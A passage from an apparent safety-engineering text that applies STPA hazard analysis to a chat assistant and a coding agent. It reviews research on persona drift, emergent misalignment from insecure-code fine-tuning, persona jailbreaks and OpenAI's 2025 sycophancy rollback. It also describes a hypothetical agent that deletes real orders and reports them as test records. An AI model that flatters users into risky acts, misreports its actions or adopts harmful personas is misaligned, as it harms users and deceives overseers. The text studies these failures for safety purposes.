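| Model | Tool calls and, in some products, replies | Tool results, users' messages, saved notes | That real orders from a trial period are test records |
| Scaffold | Runs, repeats or refuses a tool call, trims the model's input, ends a task | Error codes, counts of steps and costs | That a command did what the engineer wanted because it returned no error |
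| Automated filter | Passes or blocks a message or a tool call | The message or call, sometimes with labels on the data | That a customer's address is public |
| User | Requests, corrections and approvals | Replies, and any results the user can see | That the assistant has tested the trading rule |
| Operator | System prompt, permissions, memory settings | Logs, usage figures, complaints | That customers use the assistant only for short tasks |
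| Developer | Training, release and withdrawal of models | Test results, reports from operators and users | That a model will behave in use as it did in tests |
| Human rater | None over the model directly | The replies to be judged, and guidelines from the developer | That a confident reply is a correct one |

The same model can be a controller in one product and not in another, depending on what receives its output. If the scaffold immediately runs a tool call, the call is a command. If an engineer reads the proposed call first and decides whether to run it, the call is only information for the engineer's decision. *Integrating STPA with Large Language Models*, a short self-published paper, makes the same distinction between outputs that are control actions and outputs that are inputs to another controller.

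A *scaffold* that only passes calls along is part of an arrow in the control diagram. If it also decides something, such as which old messages to cut from an overlong conversation, it needs its own box. These decisions are easy to overlook because they look like routine data handling. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA analysis of a tool that uses a language model to help with hazard analysis. The tool's controllers are the model, a layer of checks on the output, a voting mechanism, a gate for exporting results and the engineer on call. One hazard the analysts found was that the tool might email a report while its checks still showed unresolved errors. They attribute problems of this kind to the software around the model, so replacing the model would not fix them.

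A *filter* can cause a hazard by blocking content as well as by letting it through. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to products with machine learning components, gives an example of an unsafe control action in which output validation suppresses correct answers. In example A, a filter meant to stop financial advice might remove the one reply that warned the user he could lose everything.

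Doshi and colleagues propose putting such a check in front of every tool call. In their example, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease to his calendar, and the appointment clashes with a meeting. An agent moves the meeting and reveals the nature of the appointment in its email to his colleagues. The check would look for a label marking the appointment as private and stop the email. This check is also a controller, and the labels supply part of its process model, so it would let the email through if the appointment had the wrong label.

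Users, operators and developers all count as controllers, but none of them has both a close view of one user's false belief and the power to change how the model responds to it, which matters for SC-1. Users can read the whole conversation but can't change the model. Developers can, but they usually know about conversations only through tests, samples and complaints. Operators are somewhere in between.

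*Human raters* are the doubtful case. Their judgements of replies can greatly influence the model through training, but raters don't decide how training will use those judgements or whether to release the result. By Leveson and Thomas's test, raters give the developer feedback, and the rating guidelines are the developer's commands to the raters. Mistakenly drawing raters as controllers of the model would probably make little difference to the analysis. Leveson and Thomas say that such mistakes rarely do, because a problem the analyst misses among the commands usually turns up in the fourth step, among the problems with feedback.

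### The coding agent, level by level

Example B is fairly easy to draw. From top to bottom, the levels are:

1. **The developer** trains and releases the model, and receives test results and reports from its business customers.
2. **The retailer's managers**, who are the operator, write the system prompt, decide which tables the agent can change, and arrange backups. They receive activity logs and reports of incidents.
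3. **The engineer** assigns tasks, releases records for deletion, answers the agent's questions and can stop its work. The agent's messages come back as feedback.
4. **The agent** sends commands to the database and receives query results and error messages.
5. **The database** stores the records and carries out the commands.

The retailer may leave the top level outside the boundary of its own analysis. Two arrows skip a level because the engineer can edit the database without using the agent, and the managers can withdraw the agent's permissions without asking the engineer.

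The diagram already shows one weakness, which is that the engineer learns what the agent deleted mainly from the agent's own summary. If the agent mistook real orders for test records, it will probably report that it deleted test records. SC-2 requires the owner to find out about a wrongful deletion, so the diagram should have an arrow from the database's log to the engineer. Another weakness may arise if a second engineer sets another agent to work on the same tables, because two controllers would then share a process and neither would be notified of the other's commands.

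The agent is a single box here, just as Leveson and Thomas begin with a single flight crew and divide it into pilots only if they need to. Height in the diagram represents authority, not intelligence. When the analyst divides the agent, the scaffold goes above the model, even if it is only a few hundred lines of ordinary code, because it can refuse the model's tool calls and the model can't overrule it.

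In their definition, Leveson and Thomas write that a controller typically has better information or abilities than whatever it supervises, which may not be true of an engineer who supervises a fast and knowledgeable agent. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) note in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that people have applied STPA to organisations in which one chief executive controls thousands of employees who together know far more. They also list gaps in speed and knowledge between controller and process among the causes of lost control, and say it is an open question whether the framework can apply to AI that far exceeds human ability. The chief executive example shows that an STPA diagram can include a less capable controller, but not that such a controller will be effective.

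### The chat assistant and its user

In example A, control seems to run in both directions. The user tells the assistant what to do, and the assistant's replies shape what he believes and what he is about to do with his savings. There are three reasonable ways to draw this.

The usual control diagram puts the user above the assistant, and the operator and developer above both. The user asks for opinions on his trading rule, tells the assistant to be more positive, and may be able to edit its saved notes. The assistant's replies are his feedback. He has the authority, since he can end the conversation at any time and the assistant can't order him to do anything. The diagram helps show what the user can't see. He isn't told that the memory contains a false note about his rule, and the replies look like evidence even though nobody has tested anything.

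If the user is modelled as the controller, the assistant's praise counts as feedback. The third step of STPA examines only commands, so the analyst will not ask when encouragement is hazardous or whether six weeks of it is too long. Leveson and Thomas's reassurance about mislabelled arrows covers part of this, since the fourth step should reveal that the user is getting false feedback. But questions about when something should stop belong to the third step, so a slow build-up is easier to miss.

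The second option puts the assistant above the user. Its replies become commands, such as encouraging him, questioning the rule or suggesting that he wait, and its feedback is whatever he types. The analyst now has to ask when each command would be hazardous. The diagram also shows that the assistant has only the user's account of his finances to go on.

Rismani and colleagues studied a system that warns physicians of infections in premature babies. They treat its alarm as feedback if physicians are free to ignore it, but as a control action if the hospital requires physicians to use the system, because the system then constrains their decisions. By that standard, few chat assistants control their users, who can usually ignore the answers they get.

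Some products come closer to being controllers of their users. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) reports a test conversation in which a chatbot presented as a therapist shamed a middle-aged man who had disclosed suicidal thoughts. It suggests that the label "therapist" may have lowered the user's guard and given the shaming more authority. Users don't have to obey such a chatbot, but an analysis that treats its replies only as information would miss part of the danger.

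Putting the assistant above the user has its own drawbacks. The diagram leaves out the user's instructions, including any request for enthusiasm that helped produce the praise. It also makes the user look like a machine that needs steering, and a designer who took this literally might build an assistant that manipulates people for their own good.

The remaining option is to draw two loops. In the first, the user commands the assistant and receives its replies. In the second, the controlled process is the user's belief in the trading rule and the plan that depends on it. The assistant acts on this process by praising or questioning the rule, and the user acts on it by checking the rule, consulting a friend or deciding to wait. The user is therefore above the assistant in the first loop and beside it in the second, which Leveson and Thomas's rules allow.

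*A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) offers a precedent for including a person's state of mind as a separate element in the control structure. It adds a psychological state to show how a ride could harm someone psychologically, and acknowledges that this is uncommon in a STAMP diagram.

With two loops, the analyst can see that the user's belief affects what he asks for, his requests affect the replies, and the replies strengthen the belief. The saved note carries the belief from one evening to the next. Both controllers act on a belief about the currency market, but neither gets any feedback from the market, except perhaps through a few early trades that the user mentioned.

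H-1 concerns a false belief on which a user is about to act, so the diagram for example A needs a place for that belief and therefore has two loops. The second loop adds arrows and artificially separates the user from his own beliefs. It also moves his plans inside the system boundary, although the first step left them outside. Leveson and Thomas expect analysts to revise earlier steps in this way. For an assistant that only corrects spreadsheet formulas, putting the user at the top of the diagram would usually be enough.

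### PHASE and the work that followed

Even with two loops, calling a friendly conversation "control" misses something. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that their own guideline, Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE), captures joint decisions and social influence poorly because STPA represents every relationship as control and feedback. PHASE is the natural starting point for work on STPA and AI. They cite a handful of earlier attempts, but PHASE put the method into a form that people without training in system safety could follow.

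They developed it between September 2022 and December 2023 by analysing the infection warning system, the insulin program and the image generators. These systems use very different kinds of model. The warning system, under development in the Netherlands, uses linear regression, one of the simplest statistical methods, and a clinician makes the final decision. The insulin program, under development in Canada, uses reinforcement learning, which means it learns by trial and error from rewards, and no human approves each dose.

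Rismani carried out the analyses, and her co-authors reviewed them. For the infection model she relied mainly on a published paper and one meeting with its developers, and for the insulin program on monthly meetings with two researchers. The analysis of the image generators drew on the most input, from eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants.

The team drew three boundaries in each case, around activities such as collecting data, building the model and using the product, for a total of nine control diagrams. Most of the controllers were people or teams, and the things they controlled typically included data sets. But in the insulin case, the learned program and the pump were controllers themselves.

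The researchers asked whether STPA would need major changes for models that are opaque, have uncertain abilities and produce complex outputs, and concluded that a few adaptations were enough. Because the models were opaque, the researchers drew the boundaries around people's work. If what a model has learned changes over time, PHASE records the change in the process model of whichever box contains the model. To cover the variety of possible harms, they sorted losses into threats to safety, poor performance, and social harms such as a loss of privacy. They left STPA's fourth step essentially unchanged.

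They also sorted unsafe control actions into malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and failures of communication. These categories are of limited help because they describe why a control action was wrong, which analysts examine in the fourth step. Leveson and Thomas classify unsafe control actions by whether and when a controller gave them, so an analyst can list them before knowing the causes.

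Rismani and colleagues claim four benefits for PHASE:

1. It reveals hazards that arise from the whole system, including small problems that add up.
2. It includes social causes. For example, an analyst may approve a weak safety filter because the launch date leaves no time to examine the data.
3. It links each harm to the people who could prevent it. In the storyboard case, the diagram showed that the data scientists and the analyst who set their safety requirements had no feedback loop between them, so nobody was checking whether the data met the requirements.
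4. It allows analysts to update the diagram as the model, its users and the organisation change.

The missing feedback loop is good evidence for the third benefit, because somebody could act on it. The claim about change over time is weaker, since it rests on how the diagram could be used, not on a system the team followed for years. All four claims come from the researchers' reflections on their own analyses. They did not compare PHASE with another method, and in the pilot test, four graduate students commented on an early draft. The researchers write that the pilot helped to validate the guideline, but comments from four readers can show which instructions are confusing, not whether the method finds more hazards.

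None of the three cases involved an agent, and much of the later work has tried to cover agents. Barrett and colleagues observe that AI can be both a controller and a controlled process, and they catalogue the possible arrangements, including AI under direct human control, AI that advises a human controller, and stacked control loops. They then analyse only the simplest arrangement, in which people control a process that contains an AI system already in use. This covers the engineer's supervision of the coding agent in example B, but not the agent's control of the database, because they exclude AI controllers. It also leaves out interactions between several agents.

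Carlucci and colleagues extended the approach to a coding agent inside an AI company, while Doshi and colleagues applied it to a calendar agent with three tools. Doshi and colleagues focus mostly on software controllers close to the model, as does *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, whereas PHASE concentrated on people and teams. Software controllers are easier to specify and test, but an analysis that covers only the tools will leave out the manager who decided the agent could email colleagues without approval.

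## Analysing a controller whose persona nobody designed

Every control diagram of a chat assistant has a box for the model, and the analyst has to work out how the model chooses its replies. This is fairly easy with ordinary automation. Leveson and Thomas assume that somebody specified the controller's algorithm. They have engineers assign each controller its responsibilities, and when they look for flaws in how it decides, they consider whether the engineers specified a bad algorithm, the programmers implemented a good one badly, or conditions changed until it no longer worked.

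They make a similar assumption when they explain why they based their method on systems theory. They think it suits systems that people create on purpose, where engineers know the basic design and control any changes to it. They consider complexity theory more suitable for the weather or for unplanned communities, because people can only study such behaviour as it arises.

A language model belongs partly to each group. Engineers choose its structure, training data and training method, but they don't write the rules it uses to pick a reply. A base model has no assigned job, and will write as a physician or a pirate if that fits the text it is given. Further training gives it a role and a recognisable character, the assistant persona.

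*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's writing. Persona and situation together predict behaviour, since the same person may write formally at work and casually to friends. A persona is therefore close to what STPA calls a control algorithm. However, the analyst has no specification to check this part of the controller's decision-making against, and it can change mid-conversation without anyone instructing it to.

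### What developers write down

Developers do describe the character they want. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, publishes a constitution for it, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, publishes a document called the Model Spec. Neither document is the missing specification, though both are easily mistaken for it.

According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 13*, part of an online textbook on training language models, Anthropic introduced its method of training models with written principles in December 2022. The model criticises its draft replies against these principles, such as whether an answer is truthful or encourages violence, and revises them. It also judges replies against the principles, and further training favours the ones it judged better. The principles Anthropic published in 2023 drew on the United Nations' declaration of human rights, Apple's terms of service and Anthropic's own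 research.

According to the lecture, the constitution is an input to training, not a description of how the finished model behaves. It shapes the training examples, training on those examples adjusts billions of numbers, and people find out what the result does mainly by trying it. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* calls the company's efforts to shape character "more of an art than a science". It also mentions xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a short time sometimes called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic comments.

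An analyst can still use these documents to fill in the model's responsibilities. If the constitution requires truthful answers, the analyst can list truthfulness as one of them. But the analyst can't tell from the document how the model will balance truthfulness against kindness when a lonely user shows it his life's work.

Some of an assistant's character comes from sources that nobody chose for that purpose. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a model learns to simulate many characters from its original training text, and that further training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account of the same idea, describes how Claude once told staff that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Anthropic trains Claude to be warm and conversational, but presumably did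 not train it to say that it wears clothes. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* points to a more serious consequence. If training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many people's writing, the Assistant inherits whatever values those fragments contain, including some that the developers never intended.

In 2025 the writer Nostalgebraist argued, as *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises it, that the assistant is an underspecified fictional character and that patterns from training fill the gaps. The underspecification can be overstated. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that trained assistants, unlike base models, can recognise when they are producing their own text, and that the Assistant stands apart from other characters in a model's internal representations. So the persona isn't random, and it is close to the character the developer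 aimed for.

These theories may also become outdated. A discussion of *The persona selection model* on the forum LessWrong treats it as an open question whether models will remain persona-like as developers use more reinforcement learning. If they don't, an account of the Assistant's character could become a poor guide to what a coding agent does.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Further training can also change a persona in ways its planners did not foresee. In the best-known demonstration, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help and the sample answer was code with an undisclosed security hole.

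As Betley and colleagues expected, the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on similar tasks. But it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. For instance, it said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. On a selected set of questions, 20 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. With the newer GPT-4.1, the share rose to about half.

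Betley and colleagues ran control experiments that narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training that stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. Training on the same insecure code also did not produce it when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code, say for teaching. They therefore suspect that the assistant's apparent intent in the examples matters. Along with the code, the model may have learned to act like the kind of assistant who would slip security holes into a stranger's program.

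Training on number sequences can also produce the effect. Betley and colleagues had a model continue number sequences under instructions to be "evil and misaligned", deleted the instructions, and trained GPT-4o on the sequences, which often featured numbers like 666. The trained model gave misaligned answers, especially to questions formatted like the training examples. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a stricter version, which used sequences from a misaligned model and excluded any that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations. Training on the remaining sequences could still produce misalignment, although someone inspecting them would probably have approved them.

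The 20 per cent figure applies to a few chosen questions, so it does not estimate how often such a model would misbehave with customers. The training sets were also extreme and mostly artificial, and an ordinary company's data would contain far more good examples. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage varies across questions, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could partly predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. This gives some hope of forecasting the effect, but only with access to the model's internals.

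A change that looks local may affect other behaviour, which is a problem for STPA. Suppose the furniture retailer in example B trains its coding agent on the company's old programs to teach it the house style. Its engineers would test whether the agent now writes code in that style. These experiments give them reason to test also whether it still respects the limits of a task and reports its mistakes, even though the old programs mention neither.

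### Personas that shift during a conversation

A conversation can shift a model's persona without further training. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured this using a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while producing each word. They had three openly available models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles and answer the same 240 questions in each. They then averaged each model's activations for each role and for its normal behaviour.

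The roles varied most along a line that had bards and ghosts towards one end and consultants and reviewers towards the other. The default assistant was very near the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues subtracted the average of the role-playing activations from the average for the default assistant and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. Projecting a reply's activations onto this axis measures how far the model has moved from its usual character.

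Next they ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four topics, with another language model playing the user. Conversations about coding and writing stayed near the assistant's end. Those that resembled therapy or dealt with AI consciousness moved well away from it, although nobody had asked for a different character. The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the next reply's position, but only 10 per cent of the variation in the change from the previous reply. This suggests that the persona depended mostly on the latest message rather than on momentum from earlier turns, though the earlier conversation also influenced each message.

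Drift matters for safety only if the model behaves worse as it drifts. To test this, Lu and colleagues opened conversations in each of the 275 roles with harmless questions and then asked one of 440 harmful ones. The further the first reply lay from the assistant's end, the more often the second reply was harmful. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance explained roughly 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. The role itself also mattered, as the "demon" gave more harmful answers than the "angel" although both lay about equally far from the assistant.

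When Lu and colleagues kept the activations from falling below the assistant's typical value, harmful replies to prompts that assigned a bad persona dropped by nearly 60 per cent, with no loss on their tests of ability. This suggests that the position is a cause of harmful replies and not only a symptom.

A model can gradually leave a role without anyone ending it. In one conversation, Qwen played an information broker who arranged insider trading, and it answered unethical requests in that role. When the user then asked for ordinary explanations, including how a hobby trader might do research, the model's activations returned to the assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request in about half of the repeated runs.

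Lu and colleagues used simulated users and tested three models, none of which was at the frontier even then. *ContextEcho* (2026) covers 23 more advanced models from 10 organisations and finds drift in long coding sessions, although coding kept Lu's models steady. Its sessions were much longer, which may explain the difference. Some models drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Condensing the earlier part of a session, as scaffolds do to save space, did not reliably reset the persona. But the drift was concentrated in tone and in how the models described themselves, which does not by itself show that a coding agent has done something harmful, such as deleting someone's orders.

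Personas also drift towards the default. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), researchers instructed three models to be sarcastic or cold in conversations of up to 100 turns. The sarcastic ones became less hostile and the cold ones warmer. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* cites work from 2024 in which an older model drifted significantly within eight rounds. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews suggested causes, including the system prompt's shrinking share of the input as the conversation grows, and sycophancy, the tendency to give people the responses they seem to want. An operator who relies on a system prompt to make an assistant cautious about money should probably worry about both.

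### The precedent of human controllers

STPA can already handle controllers whose minds nobody designed, since its diagrams often include pilots and plant operators. Leveson and Thomas identify unsafe control actions for a flight crew in the same way as for an autobrake. For example, they list the crew not switching off the brake control unit when the brakes behave abnormally, and they don't need a theory of the pilots' characters to do so. They consider beliefs, procedures, training and experience later, when they look for causes.

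The precedent shows that an analyst can specify what a controller must do without knowing how its mind works. There are several reasons to borrow only part of the approach, although Marks and colleagues recommend reasoning about an assistant's psychology in human terms, which would favour borrowing all of it.

Leveson and Thomas recommend involving human factors experts when people are part of the system. Those experts can draw on decades of research, for example on how people stop paying attention to a machine that rarely goes wrong. Research on model personas is only a few years old and often concerns models that have since been replaced. Its results can also differ from what we would expect of people. For example, some models fine-tuned to write insecure code went on to praise dictators in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

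People's characters are also harder to change than a model's persona. Playing a role off duty does not change how a pilot flies, and a licence would mean little if it did. No sentence affects a flight crew as much as a persona instruction can affect a model. When Lu and colleagues instructed models to adopt personas chosen to make them comply with harmful requests, between 65 and 89 per cent of the replies were harmful, compared with between 0.5 and 4.5 per cent without the personas. These were deliberate attacks, so they do not show what happens in ordinary conversations.

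Two pilots have different habits, so one may catch the other's error, but if an operator uses a second copy of a model to check the first, both may have the same weakness. Every other copy talking to a customer at that moment may have it too.

In some respects the model is easier to study than a human controller. Lu and colleagues replayed whole conversations with the same user messages and a single change inside the model, which nobody can do with a pilot. Leveson and Thomas observe that engineers can check an automated algorithm for certain errors, such as assuming that a command took effect, but that these are harder to rule out in human thinking. A language model falls between the two because engineers can test it as often as they like but can't read its rules.

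### Three treatments of the persona

The three treatments below do not come from the literature. They apply STPA's existing rules in different ways, and nobody has tested them against each other on a real product.

- **Function only.** The analyst defines the model by its job, gives it responsibilities, and leaves its persona out.
- **Persona as a mode.** The analyst makes the current persona part of the context in which a control action is or isn't safe.
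- **Model as a process.** The analyst treats the model purely as something to be controlled, and gives responsibilities only to the developer, the operator and the user.

Example A can be extended with another episode. In the second week, the user asks the assistant to play a veteran currency trader for a story he is writing. He enjoys it, and the memory stores a note that he likes answers in the trader's voice. By the fourth week he is asking about real prices, and the assistant still replies in that voice. In the sixth week he asks whether to move his savings into the trades on Monday, and the assistant answers as the trader, telling him that timid men die poor.

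That line would have been harmless in the story, but now it supports a false belief he is about to act on, which is hazard H-1. In the two-loop diagram, the assistant's encouragement is already a control action on that belief. The analyst will identify a different unsafe control action under each treatment.

| Treatment | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Function only | The assistant encourages the user to trade on his rule when nobody has tested it and he is about to invest his savings [H-1]. |
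| Persona as a mode | The assistant keeps answering as the trader after the user has begun asking about his real savings [H-1]. |
| Model as a process | The operator lets the memory carry a role-play into later sessions of a product that also answers questions about money [H-1]. |

### Function only

The entry that defines the model by its job is the most robust. It applies whether the encouragement comes from the old trader or from the ordinary cheerful assistant, so it also covers the praise in the first week, before the role-play began. Anyone with the transcript and the facts about the rule can check whether what it describes happened. It also follows Leveson and Thomas's advice to label a box with its role, whoever or whatever fills it.

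The entry gives no reason to look at the role-play. A tester working from it might open a new conversation, describe an untested trading rule and ask whether to invest. The assistant would probably urge caution, and the tester would move on.

A formula shows how misleading that test could be. *R²A* (2026) separates the *selection* of a persona from its *realisation*, meaning how the model behaves once that persona is active. This is a way of describing the output, and the model need not contain separate parts for the two. In simplified form:

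P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(persona | conversation) × P(reply | conversation, persona)

The sum runs over all the personas that the model might adopt. In an invented example, the assistant encourages an untested investment 5 per cent of the time in its default persona and 60 per cent of the time as the trader. In the developer's tests the trader appears in 2 per cent of conversations, so the overall rate is 0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.05, or about 6 per cent. By the sixth week of this user's conversation the trader appears 40 per cent of the time, so the rate is 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.05, or 27 per cent. The risk has more than quadrupled because the trader appears more often, even though the model and the rate for each persona are unchanged.

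### Persona as a mode

If the analyst includes the persona in the context, the third step also covers the role-play. The analyst then has to ask when playing the trader is safe and when it should stop, which leads to an entry for role-play that continues too long.

Leveson and Thomas set a good precedent for this by allowing the context of an unsafe control action to include the controller's state, and they give examples of automation that behaves differently in different modes. On Air France flight 447, ice blocked a pressure probe and the autopilot shut off. At the same time, the flight control system switched to a mode without stall protection. Leveson and Thomas warn that people lose track of modes, especially when automation changes mode without a human telling it to. The user in example A could likewise mistake the trader's confidence for the assistant's considered judgement, because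 nothing on the screen marks where the story ended.

Leveson and Thomas do not allow a controller's beliefs into the context of an unsafe control action, so "while the assistant takes the question to be part of the story" belongs in the fourth step. "While its persona is reckless" would be circular, for the same reason that "unsafe" is circular in a hazard. "While its replies are in the trader's voice" is acceptable because someone can check it. It also helps to distinguish the persona a model expresses from the prompt that requests it, as *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) does, because by the sixth week the user is no longer asking for a story but the model is still replying in character.

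A language model's persona is harder to identify than an aircraft's mode. Airbus's engineers defined a short list of modes, and the aircraft's computers record which one is active. Nobody has a complete list of personas, and one can blend into another. A developer could monitor the Assistant Axis, but that measures distance from the default persona and would not distinguish an angel persona from a demon persona. The operator usually has no access to activations and would have to judge the persona from the text.

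An analyst also can't examine every control action under 275 roles. Three values would probably be enough for most products: the default persona, a character that somebody requested, and a character that nobody requested. Any such list can make the default look safe, but in example A the assistant was already praising the trading rule before it played a trader.

### Model as a process

Rismani and colleagues note that an analyst can model an AI system as a probabilistic process, and much of their own work treats people as the controllers. Applied to the old trader, this approach quickly identifies things that the operator, developer and user could each change. The operator decided that the memory should keep notes about style indefinitely. The developer may have tested role-play and financial questions separately but never one after the other. The user may not know that the note exists. The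 approach also suits decisions about training, including the retailer's plan to train its agent on old code.

Its weakness is that the developer and the operator act over weeks or months, too slowly to intervene when the reply appears. The user is the only controller who can intervene in time, and he is the one with the false belief. An analysis that ended there would make him responsible for protecting himself from an error he can't see.

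The treatment fits example B even worse. The coding agent sends deletion commands to a database, and if it has no responsibilities of its own, the analyst has no natural place to record when it must not send them. The people who gave it access remain answerable for doing so, but granting access is a different control action from deletion.

The analyst can use one box to represent the model as both a process and a controller. A sensible default is to give the model responsibilities according to its function, and to give the people above it responsibilities for training, permissions and memory. The analyst can then add the persona to the context wherever the product makes a shift in persona both likely and dangerous, as in a companion app or any assistant that combines role-play with advice and a long memory. For the coding agent, the evidence so far is mostly about changes in tone, so the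 analyst could reasonably leave persona out until someone finds that it affects what the agent deletes.

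## Feedback in the conversation, in deployment and in training

An assistant can respond only to the information it receives, whatever persona it presents. In example A, it receives no information directly from the currency market, where results could show that the trading rule doesn't work.

### From a responsibility to a signal

An analyst using STPA starts with a controller's responsibility, works out what information the controller needs to meet it, and then identifies a signal that would provide that information. Working in this order can reveal such a gap while the product exists only as a diagram, whereas a designer who starts with the signals a product already collects may not notice that one is missing.

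The table applies the same steps to one responsibility in each example.

| | Example A: chat assistant | Example B: coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Stop encouraging a plan if nobody has tested the belief behind it [SC-1] | Delete only the records that the owner has released [SC-2] |
| What it must know | Whether the rule has made money over many trades, and whether the user is about to invest | Which records the engineer released, and which ones the command would delete |
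| Signal that would tell it | A full record of trades, including losses, and the user's answer about how much he will invest and when | A list of released record numbers, and a preview of the rows that the command selects |
| Signal it has now | The user's account of a few early wins, and a saved note that the rule works | The phrase "old test records", and a count of the rows already deleted |

The signals in the bottom row may be accurate but misleading. The database will correctly report that it deleted 4,000 rows, and the report would look the same if those rows were customers' orders. Leveson and Thomas warn about the same problem with sensors. For example, a wheel speed of zero suggests that an aircraft has stopped, but the wheels may have locked while it is still sliding along the runway.

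Feedback also has to arrive early enough to act on. A preview of the rows selected for deletion prevents a loss only if it arrives before the deletion, since afterwards it can only show what went wrong.

The derivation doesn't guarantee that anyone can obtain the signal. The user may not have kept a record of his trades, or he may leave out the bad ones. If the assistant can't get the information it needs, the analyst has to give the responsibility to another controller as well, or change what the assistant does when it doesn't know.

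### Fast and slow loops

The fastest feedback loop runs inside the conversation. Each user message and tool result becomes part of the model's input for its next reply, usually within seconds or minutes. The assistant in example A receives everything the user types, but it gets no sign that he has stopped sleeping or that his sister thinks the plan is mad unless he mentions it. If he closes the window and transfers his savings, the loop ends. The coding agent gets query results and error messages almost at once, but the first sign that it deleted a real order might be a customer's call about a missing sofa two weeks later.

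The deployment loop takes days or months. Ratings, complaints and incident reports reach the developer, sometimes through the operator, and may lead it to change or withdraw a product. This loop can reveal consequences that never appeared in a conversation, but it depends on people noticing that something went wrong, connecting it to the assistant and reporting it. Someone who still believes in his trading rule has no reason to complain. The retailer's customer will probably complain to the retailer, which may never tell the model's developer.

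The training loop changes the model itself. Developers turn ratings and the results of automatic checks into *rewards*, scores that training pushes the model to increase. A reply may be scored immediately, but weeks or months can pass before a new version of the model reaches users, and then it affects all of them. Scores usually cover what a rater or a program can judge at the time, so if a user gives a thumbs-up to a reply that contributes to a ruinous trade six weeks later, the training data still records the reply as good.

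These loops also affect each other. Training influences how readily a model agrees with users, its agreement influences how they rate it, and the developer may train the next version on those ratings. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to ordinary human biases. People tend to prefer information that supports what they already believe, so their ratings can teach a chatbot to validate beliefs whether or not they are accurate.

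### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because it made the model too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* followed on 2 May and gives more detail about the training and the decision to release the update.

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each one, it tested many small changes to the training separately and then combined them. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's replies on whether they are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely, so the relative weights of the signals shape how the model behaves.

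OpenAI's April update included changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In OpenAI's early assessment, the combination weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

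Before release, the update went through several kinds of check:

- **Offline tests**, which run the model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. Researchers at the company were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work had not yet become part of the release process.
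- **A trial with a small number of users**, known as an A/B test, compared the new version with the old. The users seemed to like it.
- **Expert testers** spent time talking to the model. Some thought that it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about changes in its tone and style. Sycophancy was not explicitly on the list of things for them to look for.

A few testers had misgivings about an OpenAI update that had otherwise produced good results. OpenAI released the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

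The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not only flattering people but also validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm without any retraining. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said that 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time.

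The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the evidence was only qualitative.

### Approval and benefit

In STPA's terms, OpenAI was the controller and releasing the update was its control action. Its process model included the false belief that the update was better for users. That belief could have formed without any malfunction. As far as the accounts show, the buttons recorded what people pressed, training raised the scores it was meant to raise, and the tests gave correct results for the questions they contained.

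OpenAI needed to know whether users benefited, but much of the feedback measured their approval instead. Dohnány and colleagues call this *proxy failure*, in which optimising an easily measured proxy leads away from what it is meant to represent.

The trial with users was poorly suited to reveal the problem because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of rating. A model that has learned to earn approval will probably do well in a test of approval. One error could therefore defeat both the training signal and the release check, although they looked like separate safeguards.

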